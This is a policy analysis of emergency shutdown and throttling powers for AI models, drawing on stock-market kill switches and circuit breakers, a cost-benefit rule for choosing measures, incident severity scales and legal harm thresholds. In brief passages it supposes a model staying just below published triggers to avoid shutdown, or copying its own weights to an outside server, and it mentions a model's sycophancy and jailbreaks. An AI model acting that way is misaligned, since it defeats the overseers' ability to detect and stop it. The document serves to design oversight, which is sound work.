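Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

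Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. Its assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

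The fine was tiny compared with the trading loss, which fell mostly on Knight. Knight therefore had a very strong financial reason to build a working stop but didn't. An AI developer has a weaker reason if most of the harm would fall on others, so a certificate without a realistic test would probably provide even less assurance.

The European rule is more explicit about stopping. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls an effective version essential for adequate risk management.

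The words "any or all" require a firm to be able to stop part of its trading as well as the whole. To make this practical, Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* also requires the firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. An equivalent AI rule would require a developer to keep records linking every outside action to a particular agent and account. Such records could have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when it took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

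Article 12 and the American rule complement each other. Canceling open orders does not reverse completed trades, and Article 12 does not mention preventing a faulty program from sending new orders. An automatic block like the one the American rule requires would have helped more at Knight, where millions of orders had already gone through.

European exchanges must have a kill switch too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's open orders when the member asks because it is technically unable to do so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator imposes a suspension. A regulator that suspends trading can therefore rely on the exchange, rather than the firm, to cancel the firm's open orders. SB 1047 would have given cloud companies a similar role.

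### Market-wide halts at 7, 13 and 20%

A kill switch stops one firm, while a market-wide circuit breaker stops everyone. The American version follows the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, and compares it with the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the rules:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
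|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts are the same length, and each can happen only once a day. Both give investors time to take in the news and exchanges time to collect orders for an orderly reopening. A 20% fall has a much harsher effect, because nobody can sell shares on the exchanges until the next trading day.

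Regulators needed several attempts to arrive at these numbers. They introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and set the thresholds in points. The lower one, 250 points, was then a 12% fall. By October 1997 it had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The Dow reached it on October 27, halting trading for the first time. After the market reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day.

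SEC staff concluded that the thresholds had been far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges raised them to falls of 10, 20 and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The present levels date from 2012.

The point thresholds failed because the law kept them fixed while their meaning changed. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold could become outdated in a similar way unless CISA keeps updating it.

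### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% halt took effect four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Trading time before the halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 4 minutes | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 6 minutes | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 1 second | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator set up at the SEC's request, found that the system had worked as intended. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also found that second-to-second jumps in quoted prices were unusually large on the four days, but soon after each reopening they settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring. It concluded that the halts had calmed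 the market without causing harm.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the mechanism worked. The group consisted of exchanges and self-regulators advised by large trading firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. Comparing the four days with other days also can't show what would have happened on any of them, such as March 16, if trading had continued.

Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to isolate the effect of circuit breakers by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group (a difference-in-differences design). They found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. On balance, Li and Yao think the halts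 helped stabilize the market.

*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the exchanges' trade association, is more favorable. It found that on average trading costs fell and selling pressure eased after the halts.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more doubtful. As Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the thresholds, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. Prices may have been falling simply because the news was terrible. The 2020 evidence therefore suggests only that short halts did little damage and may have helped.

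The Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, contracts on the future value of the index, did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, roughly a minute late. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

Regular testing may have prevented more problems. The systems that distribute market data run circuit-breaker tests four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it in September 2020.

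None of this shows how well the full set of steps works. Vereckey reports that the 13% and 20% halts had never been triggered, so the recent American record covers only a single 15-minute pause.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's circuit breaker, which had two closely spaced thresholds, took effect on January 1, 2016, after a year in which share prices soared and then crashed. A 5% move in the CSI 300, the main index of Chinese shares, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

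On January 4, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the loss reached 7% at 1:33. On January 7, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading reopened. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker the next day, after it had been in force for four trading days and the market had lost more than 10% of its value.

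Many commentators blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who expect a trading halt rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger the halt. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in minute-by-minute data for contracts on three Chinese share indexes. For CSI 300 contracts, they detected sudden price jumps in 0.48% of minutes during the ten trading days before the circuit breaker began, and in 1.6% of minutes while it was in force.

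Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. Moving one percentage point closer raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points. This pattern did not appear in an earlier period when the index fell just as sharply without a circuit breaker. However, prices were no more likely to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. The jump result is based on only ten jumps, which is very few for a model with 15 explanatory variables, and it was not statistically significant for one of the three indexes.

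Other evidence from China supports this conclusion. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to steady the market and kept prices from adjusting promptly to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that reached their individual daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull toward those ceilings grew sixfold when the index came within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt.

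### Whether a known threshold attracts trading

The best evidence of a magnet effect outside China comes from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's mathematical model, a halt is risky for investors because they cannot sell if more bad news arrives. Some therefore sell as the market nears the threshold, and prices must fall further to attract buyers. In data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that as the market came closer to a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely. Large falls tend to make markets volatile anyway, so it is hard to isolate the circuit breaker's effect.

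The exchanges' trade association reached the opposite conclusion from the March 2020 data, finding that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%. It argued that prices kept falling after the 7% halts and then stopped short of 13%, so investors did not seem to be drawn to either number. This is a weak argument about the 7% threshold, because a magnet effect would appear before the halt. From when the current rules took effect until the group's report, the index fell by at least 6% on only five days. It reached 7% on four of them, which could reflect either a magnet effect or very bad days.

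A magnet effect probably exists in some markets, and the spacing of the thresholds may influence how much damage it does. In 1997 and in China, the second threshold was two or three percentage points beyond the first, and the market hit both on the same day. In March 2020, when the gap was six points, the market never reached the second threshold. These are very few cases, and the markets differed in other ways. Still, if two steps are close together, officials have little time to see whether the first has worked.

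How well a circuit breaker works also depends on what triggers it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility reaches a set level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Chen recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets. Chen also suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorder, since a large price fall can be a reasonable response to bad news.

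### What carries over to AI

The most useful precedent for AI is a preset trigger that sets off an automatic response. Knight's managers could see the position growing, but nothing stopped the orders. An AI developer could cap measurable activity, such as how many outside computers an agent contacts or how much money it spends, and have software suspend the agent when it passes the cap. Regular tests are also a useful precedent, especially tests that involve every company that would have to act, because a developer and its cloud providers may each have a sensible plan that does not work with the others'.

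Publishing the steps in advance helps people prepare. Investors know that a trading halt after a 7% market fall lasts 15 minutes, while Anthropic's customers did not know in June 2026 when Fable 5 would return. But publishing the exact triggers is riskier for AI than for markets. A criminal who knows the limit can stay just below it, and a model trying to avoid a shutdown might do the same. It would be sensible to publish the responses but keep some detection thresholds secret.

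In a market-wide halt, exchanges also need not fear losing customers to a rival, because all American stock exchanges stop together. Officials could do the same for AI only when a danger affected several companies' models at once.

*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) found that suspending trading in one stock may not improve trading in that stock, but helps keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. Suspending a hacked AI service could likewise protect the systems connected to it, even before anyone has repaired the service.

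The 7, 13 and 20% steps are much harder to copy for AI. A computer recalculates the S&P 500 every second, and everyone accepts the result as a measure of how far prices have fallen. AI danger has no such scale, partly because the harms differ so much in kind. Even with an almost perfect measure, regulators changed the thresholds repeatedly over 24 years, and economists still disagree about them.

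Stopping a market also tends to do unusually little harm. After a 15-minute halt, investors still own their shares and can trade them again. A hospital that loses access to an AI model for 15 minutes may have to delay urgent work, and the June order lasted almost three weeks.

A 15-minute trading halt may itself remedy a market panic, because it gives investors time to calm down, read the news and change their minds. An AI model with a dangerous fault will still have it when it restarts unless engineers have repaired it during the pause. In this respect the model is much more like Knight's router than a panicking market, so rules for AI could borrow more from the duties on trading firms than from market-wide halts.

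## Matching the response to the severity of the risk

Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI model have no numerical threshold like the 7% fall in share prices that halts stock trading. The AI Kill Switch Act's optional framework refers to the "severity and immediacy" of a risk, but the U.S. House text doesn't specify how severe or immediate a risk must be to justify shutdown instead of throttling. One way to justify a measure is to compare its costs with the harm it would prevent.

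### A rule for comparing measures

Suppose that if nobody acts, there is a probability p of a harm that would cost H. A measure removes a share r of that risk at a cost of C, which includes lost business and any harm the measure itself causes, such as delayed treatment at a hospital that relied on the model. The expected total cost is the harm that remains plus the cost of the measure:

pH(1 − r) + C

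The best choice is the one with the lowest total. Doing nothing is also a choice, with r and C both at zero.

A harsher measure usually removes more of the risk and costs more. If the milder measure has r₁ and C₁ and the harsher one has r₂ and C₂, the harsher one pays when the extra harm it prevents, pH(r₂ − r₁), is greater than its extra cost, C₂ − C₁. The switch therefore comes at:

p = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ [H(r₂ − r₁)]

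All the figures in the following example are invented. H is $10 billion, and a company can choose among three measures.

| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Cost | Best once p passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | 30% | $5 million | 0.17% |
| Capability restriction | 70% | $30 million | 0.63% |
| Shutdown | 98% | $300 million | 9.6% |

Moving from a capability restriction to a shutdown costs another $270 million and removes another 28% of the risk. If the harm were certain, that 28% would be worth $2.8 billion, so the shutdown is worth its extra cost once p, the probability of harm, exceeds 270 ÷ 2,800, or about 9.6%. At a p of 2%, the expected total cost is $200 million for doing nothing, $145 million for throttling, $90 million for a capability restriction and $304 million for a shutdown.

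In this example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster is enough to justify disabling a capability, but justifying a shutdown takes a chance of nearly one in ten. The difference is large because disabling the capability already removes most of the risk with little disruption, and a shutdown would cause much more disruption to remove the rest.

The probability that justifies each step depends on these figures. If customers had good fallback systems and a shutdown cost $100 million instead of $300 million, it would be worth the cost once p passed 2.5%. A company whose customers are well prepared should therefore be willing to shut down on weaker evidence. If the harm were ten times as large, each step would be justified at a tenth of the original probability.

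### Why the way the harm arises matters

The share of the risk that a measure removes depends heavily on how the model would cause harm. Throttling does little if one output is enough, as with a pathogen design, but much more against a flood of fraudulent messages. Changing only the share of the risk that throttling removes gives these results:

| Measure | 30% (original) | 2% (one output is enough) | 65% (harm grows with volume) |
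|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | 0.17% | Never best | 0.08% |
| Capability restriction | 0.63% | 0.43% | 5% |
| Shutdown | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The harm costs $10 billion in all three columns. At a p of 2%, the company should disable the capability if one output is enough to cause the harm, but only throttle the model if the harm grows with the volume of outputs. A scale based only on severity would put both dangers at the same level and recommend the same measure for each.

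Attackers can also switch to another model. If half of the risk would move elsewhere, each measure removes half as much risk, and the p needed to justify each step doubles, reaching about 19% for a shutdown. If every attacker could switch easily, no measure would be worth taking. Anthropic made essentially this argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak, but it does not apply to a fault in one particular model.

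A company can also use the cost rule to rank combinations of measures. It could treat "throttle everyone and filter one subject" as a single measure with its own cost and effect. But it can't calculate that effect by adding the separate effects of throttling and filtering, since both may stop the same attacks.

### Immediacy, and the cost of waiting

Two dangers can be equally likely and equally severe but leave very different amounts of time to act. Suppose the costs in the example cover 20 days, so a shutdown costs $15 million a day and a capability restriction costs $1.5 million a day. Suppose also that the chance of the harm over those 20 days is 5%.

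If that chance is spread evenly, it is 0.25% a day, and the expected harm is $25 million a day. A capability restriction is clearly better than a shutdown, because the daily total is $9 million with the restriction and $15.5 million with a shutdown.

Suppose that half of the danger falls on the first day, perhaps because criminals have already begun an attack. The expected harm for that day is $250 million. The total cost that day would be $76.5 million with a restriction and $20 million with a shutdown. From the second day, the danger is low enough that a restriction is better again. The company should therefore shut the model down for a day and then restore it with a filter, even though a shutdown for the full 20 days would cost far more than a restriction.

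Always ranking shutdown as the last resort leaves out this option, because it treats a one-day shutdown as more drastic than a year-long filter. The ranking should also account for how long each measure lasts. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, refers only to tools that match an incident's severity. The bill's wording on emergency orders is better because it refers to the incident's "nature and immediacy," which can cover both how the harm arises and how soon.

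Waiting to gather evidence also adds expected harm. In the evenly spread case, a day of investigation without any restriction would add $25 million, which might be worth accepting to avoid a $300 million mistake. In the urgent case, the same day would add $250 million, so the company should restrict the model first and investigate afterward.

### False alarms

The probability in the cost rule is the chance of harm after accounting for how often alarms are wrong. This chance can be low even when the monitor is good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monitor examines a million situations, of which 100 are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so each alarm has about a 0.9% chance of being correct.

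If each real danger would lead to the $10 billion harm, an alarm justifies a capability restriction but falls well short of justifying a shutdown. A second check with the same accuracy would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so the chance that the danger is real would be about 45%, which easily justifies a shutdown.

This is a good argument for an automatic but mild first response, followed by a quick check before anything harsher. The check has to be independent, because a second monitor that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little, as does a second official who has read the same company report.

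A developer can also choose how many false alarms to accept. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch dangerous requests, but it also means they block more harmless requests from programmers and security staff. The same capability restriction can therefore be mild or fairly harsh, depending on how large the company makes the margin.

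### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule gives a $10 billion loss the same weight whether or not people can recover from it. If officials gave irreversible harm, such as deaths, three times the weight, the thresholds in the original example would fall to a third of their values, and a shutdown would be worthwhile once the risk reached about 3.2%.

A shutdown that interrupts hospitals can do irreversible harm too, so the extra weight has to apply to both sides of the comparison.

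*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a harm is irreversible separately from how severe it is. It considers whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the affected technology and return society to its earlier state. Some of these may be possible when others are not. For example, a company might regain control of an agent in an hour, but the private data the agent published might stay public permanently. Stopping the agent would then only prevent further leaks.

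### Probabilities that nobody knows

Even rough estimates of the danger are useful because the thresholds between responses are far apart. In the original example, a capability restriction is the best response anywhere between 0.63% and 9.6%. Experts who put the danger at 1% and 8% should therefore recommend the same measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

If experts' estimates fall on either side of a threshold, the response depends on the average. An official who gives equal weight to estimates of 1% and 30% should use 15.5% and shut the model down. A single high estimate can have a lot of influence on the average, so the official should ask how each expert arrived at their number.

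The method becomes much less useful for the largest catastrophes. If H is $10 trillion, a shutdown is worth its cost once the probability of harm reaches about one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-5,000 chance of an unprecedented disaster from a one-in-50,000 chance, but only the first would justify a shutdown. An official could justify almost any shutdown by imagining a sufficiently large disaster. A reasonable safeguard is to require evidence of a specific way this model could cause the harm, rather than accepting a small probability alone.

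### Whose costs count

A company deciding for itself will use different probability thresholds from a government. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm but the whole cost of the restriction, it will take each step at ten times the government's threshold. It would throttle the model at 1.7%, restrict a capability at 6.3% and shut down only at about 96%. A well-informed company acting in its own interest might therefore leave a dangerous model running, which is a strong argument for liability or a government order.

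Officials can make the opposite mistake. An official whom the public would blame for an attack, but not for lost business, might count only a tenth of the cost of a shutdown. If that official counted the full cost of milder measures, a $300 million shutdown would look no more expensive than a $30 million capability restriction, and the official would always choose the shutdown. The procedure for issuing orders should therefore require officials to estimate what a shutdown would cost users and publish as much of the estimate as they safely can.

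### Scales that grade incidents

Existing severity scales mostly determine who hears about an incident and how quickly. They rarely determine what to switch off.

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which CISA uses for attacks on computer systems, gives each incident a score from 0 to 100. LIFARS (2018), a security company, lists its eight factors:

- how badly the incident disrupts services;
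- what the attackers have been seen doing;
- where in the network they did it;
- who they appear to be;
- what information is affected;
- how hard recovery will be;
- how far other sectors depend on the victim;
- the potential impact.

According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national policies, the system multiplies each factor's score by its weight and adds the results. The total places the incident in one of six priority levels, from baseline to emergency. The level influences how urgently CISA responds, what help it offers, what reporting it requires and whether it recommends involving senior leaders. No level requires the victim to disconnect anything.

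CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) assign the highest level to incidents that pose an "imminent threat" to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. The next level, "severe," is for incidents likely to have a significant impact on areas such as public health or national security. Only the top definition clearly requires the danger to be imminent, so the scale partly combines severity with immediacy.

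Federal agencies reporting an incident do not have to identify the attacker, assess how far other sectors depend on them or estimate the potential impact, because CISA assesses these itself. This arrangement would suit AI well, because a developer often does not know which hospitals use its model through another company's product. A government agency could collect that information from many companies, and the developer could report the incident immediately.

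The averaging would suit AI less well. If difficulty of recovery counted for 10% of the score, an incident rated the worst possible on recovery and zero on everything else would get 10 out of 100, even if thieves had just copied a model's weights. LIFARS cautions that the score is not absolute, because organizations will care about different factors. An AI scale would need some conditions that lead to a high level regardless of the average.

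Britain's scale is more explicit about the response. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into six categories, from a national emergency to attacks on individuals, and states who typically responds to each and what they do. Only the NCSC and law enforcement teams can assign a category. A similar rule would have helped in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5.

In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a guide that sorts incidents involving generative AI services into ten types and four levels of severity. The levels in the December 2024 draft were particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that an incident's level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and how serious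 the business losses are.

Providers must report incidents at level 3 or above immediately, while lower ones go through routine reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide also calls on providers to prepare different emergency measures for different types and levels of incident. This is better than using level alone, since a data leak and a stream of dangerous instructions may be equally severe but need different responses. Business losses are a poor measure of some dangers, however, because a model that gives someone a pathogen design may cost the provider nothing until the person uses it.

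### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the jailbreak scale it is developing with other companies. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
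- **Breadth:** how many different attacks the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain and breadth mostly concern how large the harm could be, while the other two concern how quickly it could happen. Together they are close to the "severity and immediacy" in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they give more detail about what officials would need to find out.

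The total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough alone, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. This partly fixes a problem with adding scores, since a hard-to-find technique that gives experts extraordinary help could get the same total as a mediocre one that anyone can use.

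A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero too, by Anthropic's account of its tests. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of a dispute that was still recent when the company wrote the scale. The principle may still be sound, but comparison with other models has a serious drawback. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can point to the other four and give its own jailbreaks a low score. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by not counting other general-purpose models as public sources.

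The scale gives more guidance on rating a jailbreak's severity than on responding to it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that people are actively using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity, but it did not commit to a particular measure or to a shutdown. A government using the scale would still have to decide which levels justify a filter, which justify suspension and how quickly the company must act.

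Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already roughly grade individual requests by risk. They are supposed to block ransomware and sabotage outright. They also block work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company has better ways to limit access to trusted users. They are not meant to block debugging or routine repairs, though they block some of that work by mistake because of their safety margin. A company can therefore match restrictions to the danger of each task instead of using one setting for the whole model.

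### Death and damage thresholds in American laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly set a single threshold instead of scaling the response to the severity of the risk. Their thresholds differ in the amount of harm required and in what happens when a case crosses them. The Illinois figures come from a bill quoted by The New American. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text as California's SB 53.

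| Law or bill | Harm to people | Damage | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, with no number | $500 million | Banning models that pose an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Defining the risks that safety frameworks must cover |
| Illinois bill | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Defining "critical harm" |
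| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 killed | At least $100 million | Identifying one kind of incident that allows an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Allowing an order when the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 killed or severely injured | More than $1 billion | Allowing a court to stop a model when the risk is imminent |

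The AI Kill Switch Act has the lowest numerical thresholds, but its power is not necessarily the easiest to use, because the ten deaths in its threshold must already have happened.

These thresholds also do not correspond to any particular response. With the invented costs from the original example, a harm of $1 billion would justify a shutdown only if its probability were at least about 96%. A harm of $100 million would never justify one, because the shutdown would cost three times as much. Throttling could still be worth its cost in both cases. Lawmakers can sensibly use a fairly low threshold to allow some response, as long as they do not treat meeting it as proof that a shutdown is proportionate.

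An order under the AI Kill Switch Act cannot prevent the deaths or damage that triggered it, so the secretary should base the measure on the harm likely to come next. That may mean a harsh restriction for a smaller incident that is spreading and none for a deadly fault that engineers have already repaired.

### What critics of numerical thresholds have found

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight such criteria and tested them on ten documented incidents. The criteria determine whether an incident needs an international response, not whether a company should restrict its model. Five incidents qualified, two led to a milder alert and three needed no international response. The researchers designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the test is better for finding weaknesses in the criteria than for measuring how often they occur.

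The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that build up from many small cases. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak in the January 2026 episode. One image might rank as level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while millions together might reach level 4 or 5.

SB 53's definition refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding related cases together. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with EU rules that require financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would help clarify whether a dozen fatal pieces of medical advice count as one occurrence or twelve under the AI Kill Switch Act.

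The scale was a poor fit even after the researchers grouped related harms. The deepfakes and a case involving psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's quantified descriptions. Distress and loss of dignity are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. A danger can be serious because it does moderate damage in many ways, and a scale that rates one category at a time will miss it.

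Numerical thresholds also miss a wide range of harms that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues imagine a security breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but kills nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage. The EU's financial rules cover more of this range by using several measures, including whether a failure affects more than 10% of customers, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000.

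But vague standards fail in a different way. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health," and developers have no agreed way to measure when harm becomes serious. With a numerical threshold, a company at least knows what it must look for and a judge has something to check. It would probably be better to use more thresholds, covering more kinds of harm, and let officials take milder measures below them.

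A few dangers require a response before any harm occurs. The World Health Organization, for example, requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose treating AI risks similarly when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Stolen model weights are an example, because the developer may see the theft but not what the thief does next. Under SB 53, however, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

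Other harms never begin as a distinct incident. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean the chatbot caused them. If officials treated this as a permanent emergency, the label would soon lose its meaning, but a problem this large still needs a response.

Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud. A sudden rise after an update could trigger a rollback. This would suit a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which arrived with a particular release. The method depends on a reasonable starting rate, though, because a company that measures only change can treat a high but steady level of harm as normal. Companies would also need to agree on what to count before anyone could compare their figures.

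### Fixed lines based on what a model can do

Developers often base their thresholds on a model's capabilities so that they don't have to estimate the probability of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes these thresholds as "if-then commitments," a term from Holden Karnofsky. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely can still agree on this kind of commitment.

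Risk is still difficult to measure, however. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry group treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be hard. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This was sensible because the safeguards left the model available, but the same doubt would be a much weaker reason for a shutdown.

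A two-stage threshold can make such doubts easier to handle. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, written with the social enterprise Concordia AI, has "yellow lines" that call for closer oversight and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. The yellow line gives the developer time to prepare controls before it needs them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would be modeled on the US categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory's level determines its safeguards before an accident, and AI hazard levels could likewise require developers of the most dangerous models to have throttling, filters and rollback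 tested and ready. The system would still need separate rules for choosing among these measures in an emergency, since two incidents involving the same model can be very different.

There is also a good argument for keeping some thresholds fixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. METR's policy director worried that abandoning "binary thresholds" could let risk rise gradually without any single point at which a company had to stop. The cost rule has the same weakness, because a company under commercial pressure can lower its estimate of p slightly each time. Developers could reduce this danger by fixing a few responses in advance, such as suspending any model that copies its own weights to an outside server, and using the cost rule for everything else.
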